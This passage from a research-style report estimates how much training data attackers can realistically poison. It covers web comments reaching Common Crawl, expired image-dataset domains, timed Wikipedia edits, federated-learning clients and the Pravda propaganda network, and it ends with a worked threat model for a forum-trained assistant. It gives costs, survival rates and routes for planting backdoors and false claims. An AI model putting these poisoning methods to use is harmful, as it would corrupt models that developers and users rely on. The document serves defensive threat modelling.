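The overall rate is 0.13%. The gibberish backdoor described earlier was planted with 250 documents. To get that many poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages chosen at random. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. About 6,300 comments would be enough if the attacker posted only on pages that have them.

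The 3.4% figure is probably too high, because it counts every page with signs of a comment system. In a related count, only 23% of such pages let visitors post without creating an account, and spam protection not visible in archived copies would block some of those posts. The filtering rates come from a single pipeline, so another developer's could be quite different. Document-level deduplication made no difference, probably because the pages containing the comments were all different. Tailoring comments to the filters may not help an attacker much. When GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrote comments using feedback from the pipeline, the comments did not survive filtering significantly more often.

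However, 250 comments contain far less poisoned text than 250 of the documents in the backdoor experiments. The comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them total about 9,400 words, whereas 250 documents total about 420,000 tokens. Nobody has shown that an attacker can plant a backdoor with only 9,400 words.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of poison almost completely. In the same study, gibberish survived rewriting in 1.2% of documents and trigger words in 6.7%, but claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%. If a developer rewrote everything, an attacker would need about 80 times as many pages to plant gibberish, but only about 1.5 times as many to plant claims of this kind.

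Some content that an attacker can easily place online does not reach Common Crawl. Anyone can buy advertising space on thousands of sites, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl, because the ads load only when a browser runs the page's code. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that Common Crawl also leaves out pages that require a login, which excludes much of social media.

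### Expired domains and well-timed edits

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If the owner of a domain lets it expire, someone else can buy it and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of each dataset an attacker could buy this way. For every dataset they priced, an attacker could buy control of at least 0.01% of the images for no more than $60 a year. The table shows how much $1,000 would buy in five of these datasets, with counts calculated from the size of each dataset.

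| Dataset | Released | Share on expired domains | Share for sale at $1,000 | Images for sale at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | About 190 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | About 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | About 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | About 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | At least 0.01% | About 230,000 |

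PubFig looks the most exposed if the budget is a percentage, because its domains have had longer to expire, but the least exposed if the budget is a count, because it contains only about 60,000 images. Even a new dataset is exposed, because some domains expire during the months it takes to collect. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could already have gained control of 0.1% of its images by buying expired domains for less than $1,000.

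An attacker can change a picture but not its caption, so only some of the images for sale are useful. Carlini and colleagues looked for suitable captions among LAION-400M images they could have bought for $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 of these images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in a private copy and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of trials. In a second test, also with 1,000 images, a safety filter classed a harmless picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. An arbitrary LAION-400M image costs about 0.15 cents at the $60 price, while a useful one may cost up to a dollar, so a budget based on the cheapest images overstates what an attacker can do.

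Carlini and colleagues also studied edits to Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which preserve any bad edit that is live when the page is copied. The snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make an edit shortly before it reaches a given page. The researchers used records of past edits and reversions, without editing Wikipedia themselves, to estimate that at least 6.5% of such edits would end up in the English snapshot. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

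This 6.5% is the share of malicious edits that survive into a snapshot. An attacker would have to edit every article to corrupt 6.5% of Wikipedia, and editing limits would stop them long before they finished. Getting 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot would take about 3,800 edits.

#### What has changed since

Six of the image datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short codes used to check whether a file has changed since it was collected. The most popular download tool can check them, but only if the user turns this on. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Checking also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images originally in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes, mostly because sites had resized or re-encoded the others.

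For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested taking snapshots in random order or holding each one back for a day so volunteers can correct it. They estimated that a day's delay would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains for poisoning. They found one suspicious domain in CC-3M, whose new owner was serving advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. The search dates from 2022 and the prices from 2023, so a new threat model would need new measurements.

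### Phones that train a shared model

In federated learning, phones or other devices, called clients, train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting model updates to a server, which averages them. Google has used this method for its Gboard keyboard. An attacker can alter the data on some clients, or break into their software and send false updates directly.

Researchers had often assumed that attackers controlled 20% to 50% of clients. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that this is far too many. For an app with a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. They propose at most 0.1% for attackers who only alter data and 0.01% for those who break into the software. These limits come from earlier surveys and discussions with experts, not from field measurements.

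With plain averaging and no defence, attacks of this size did limited damage to a model that recognises handwritten characters. Altered data on 0.1% of clients lowered its accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, while false updates from 0.01% of clients lowered it to 73.4%. With robust averaging methods, corrupting even 1% of clients usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. These attacks aimed to reduce accuracy in general, so the results do not show how many clients an attacker would need to corrupt to plant a backdoor.

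The limits also correspond to very different numbers of devices for services of different sizes. For an app with a billion users, 0.01% is 100,000 phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a phone at about $25, so buying that many would cost about $2.5 million. For a service with 10,000 clients, 0.1% is ten devices. A small service therefore can't assume the same percentage applies to it.

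An attacker's share of the data can also be much larger than its share of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues allow a poisoned client to hold up to 100 times as much data as an average one. If 0.1% of clients each hold that much, they supply about 9% of all the data. Capping how much each client may contribute prevents this, and it was a very effective defence against altered data in their experiments.

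The proposed limits assume that the service can keep out fake clients. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) includes attackers who create fake clients instead of taking over real ones. Its cost estimates work out to $1 per fake client and $100 per compromised one. In one comparison, 5% of the clients were malicious in both cases, and the server scaled down unusually large updates. The fake clients cost $179 and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while the compromised ones cost $17,000 and lowered it by 3.0 points. A threat model that gives only the 5% figure therefore leaves out a nearly hundredfold difference in cost.

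### Evidence from deployed systems

Text published to influence language models may never reach a training set, and text that does may not affect the model's answers. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that someone intended to influence a model, that the text was in its training data, and that the text changed its answers. This is harder to establish for chatbots that search the web, because they can repeat a page that was never in their training data.

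The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites with no connection to the newspaper. *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports more than 3.7 million articles, which repurpose material from Russian news outlets and Telegram channels. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" write only of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots.

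Other people say openly that they want to corrupt training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes campaigners who want to fill the web with misleading material, and artists who use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures to disrupt training. The article gives no measurements of how much of this material developers collect or how it affects their models.

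#### What reaches the archive

DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl, *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), found that by November 2025 the archive held about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site, up from 37 a year earlier. A single monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one release, they would make up 0.002% of it. The 40,000 pages are 160 times the number of documents that planted the gibberish backdoor, but the comparison means little because the articles make many different claims and share no trigger. Dividing the 40,000 pages by the 3.7 million articles would not give a capture rate, because the larger figure covers the whole network in all its languages.

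DFRLab looked for effects by giving a large Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening sentence of known articles and checking whether it could continue them. The test could not cover most of the network's articles, because the network published them after the model's training data ended in December 2023. The table lists the evidence for the network and for other sources.

| Material | Intent to influence models | Presence in Common Crawl | Effect on the model tested |
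|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network, English site | Suspected | About 40,000 pages by late 2025 | Not testable |
| An article by the Russian broadcaster RT | Not shown | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Continued almost word for word |
| A site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Not shown | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | None found |
| News sites in the Chinese network Glassbridge | Not shown | Pages without their text | None found |

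The RT article suggests that repeating one text matters more than publishing many different ones. But this is a single article, and the model may have learned it from copies that Common Crawl does not hold. Meta may also have filtered out the Doppelgänger site. The Glassbridge articles, like the advertisements, are missing from the archive because their text loads only in a browser, though the archive does contain press releases from the same sites.

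The evidence supports only the claims that some propaganda is in the archive and that one model had memorised some of it. DFRLab draws a broader conclusion, that propaganda has already compromised training data. A model that can complete an article from its first sentence will not necessarily repeat the article's claims when a user asks about the subject.

#### What chatbots repeat

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) disputes that figure, saying that NewsGuard relied on obscure prompts and counted answers that mentioned a claim only to call it false.

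In their own test, Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited the network's sites, but only four of those used them to support a false claim. Almost all the citations came in answers to questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. They therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable material.

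The study used only 13 questions, all asked on one day in April 2025, so it cannot show how often ordinary users see such claims. Deliberate manipulation is also possible in a data void, since an attacker could pick a neglected subject because a few pages would dominate the search results. The chatbots could look up the sites when they answered, so their citations are evidence about retrieval. To find out what a model learned in training, a researcher would have to switch off its search tool and compare it with a model trained without the suspect pages.

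A threat model needs a separate budget for retrieval, measured by the number of pages an attacker can get into the results for one query. The size of the training set doesn't matter for this budget. A company can block a domain from its search tool immediately, but removing the domain's influence from a trained model may require retraining. Developers can also remove an attacker's pages before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes excluding domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, which its developers believed was the first use of this kind of filtering.

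Blocking domains misses copies that reach a dataset through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia's sources and in notes that X users attach to posts. A thorough list of entry points would include both.

### Official descriptions of an attacker

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. One of the capabilities it lists is control over part of the training data. This category covers both someone who can add a single forum post and someone who controls half the forum, so a developer who uses it still has to estimate how much of the data an attacker could control.

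The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners issued guidance on securing AI data in the same year. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, the recommended steps include verifying where data came from when collecting it and checking its quality. A developer can take both steps without estimating how many records an attacker could place, but logs from these checks help with that estimate because they show which posts came from new accounts and how many posts the filters rejected.

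### A worked threat model for forum posts

Suppose a company fine-tunes a support assistant on 100,000 posts from a public computer-repair forum. The company worries that someone will use the forum to make the assistant recommend a harmful program to people who ask how to recover deleted files. The figures in this example are invented.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Where the figure should come from |
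|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that one attacker can keep active | 5 | 20 | 50 | Past spam campaigns on the forum |
| Posts per account before collection | 20 | 50 | 100 | Posting limits and the length of the collection period |
| Share that moderators miss | 30% | 50% | 80% | An audit of spam that moderators found late |
| Share that passes the company's filters | 5% | 20% | 50% | Marked test posts in a private copy of the data |
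| Poisoned posts in the training set | 2 | 100 | 2,000 | The product of the factors above |

The high estimate is about a thousand times the low one, because the uncertainty in each row multiplies the uncertainty in the rows above it. The company can narrow the range cheaply by testing its own filters. If 20% of realistic test posts get through, the range shrinks to between 6 and 800. The published survival rate of 5.5% for web pages with comments is a poor substitute, because it comes from different filters applied to whole pages.

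With the wider range, the company could write its threat model as follows.

| Element | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | New posts from ordinary accounts, excluding stolen moderator accounts and break-ins at the company | Forum permissions and the company's access logs |
| Unit | One post, counted after deduplication | The format of the training data |
| Size limit | Any text of up to 500 tokens | The company cuts longer posts |
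| Total or fraction | A total number of added posts, with no changes to other people's posts | Forum permissions |
| Attacker's knowledge | All existing posts and any published filter rules, but not the final selection of posts | The forum is public and the selection is not |
| Goal | A harmful recommendation on one topic | The company's review of possible harms |
| Estimate | 100 posts, with a range of 2 to 2,000 | The calculation above |
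| Repetition | Three passes through the data, so about 300 exposures | Training settings |
| Cost | $20 to $50 for 20 to 50 accounts, plus the work of writing posts | An assumed price of $1 per account, which needs checking |
| Budget to test against | 2,000 posts | The top of the range |

When an attack targets one topic, the posts on that topic need to be counted separately. If the forum has 400 honest posts about recovering files, 100 poisoned posts would make up 20% of the posts on that topic, and 2,000 would make up 83%.

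The statement also shows which theorems could apply. The attacker sees the clean posts before acting, so a guarantee against an oblivious adversary is not enough. The attacker can only add posts, so a certificate that counts additions applies directly, but it would have to cover 2,000 additions. If the company later lets forum members edit old posts, each edit counts as two changes, and the estimate has to be redone.

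#### A percentage in place of a count

Suppose the company had written only that an attacker can corrupt 0.1% of the data, which is 100 posts in 100,000. A year later, it adds 900,000 posts from the forum's closed archive, none of them about recovering files. The same 100 poisoned posts are now 0.01% of the data, so a manager concludes that the risk has fallen by 90%.

The attacker still needs 20 accounts and the same amount of work, and the poisoned posts still make up 20% of the material on the topic. As in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, there is little reason to expect the extra clean data to protect against the attack.

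An engineer who keeps the 0.1% and applies it to the million posts makes the opposite mistake and gets a budget of 1,000 posts. That is ten times the original estimate, even though the attacker couldn't post to the closed archive. If the company had instead added nine equally open forums, the attacker could have posted on those too, and 1,000 might have been about right.
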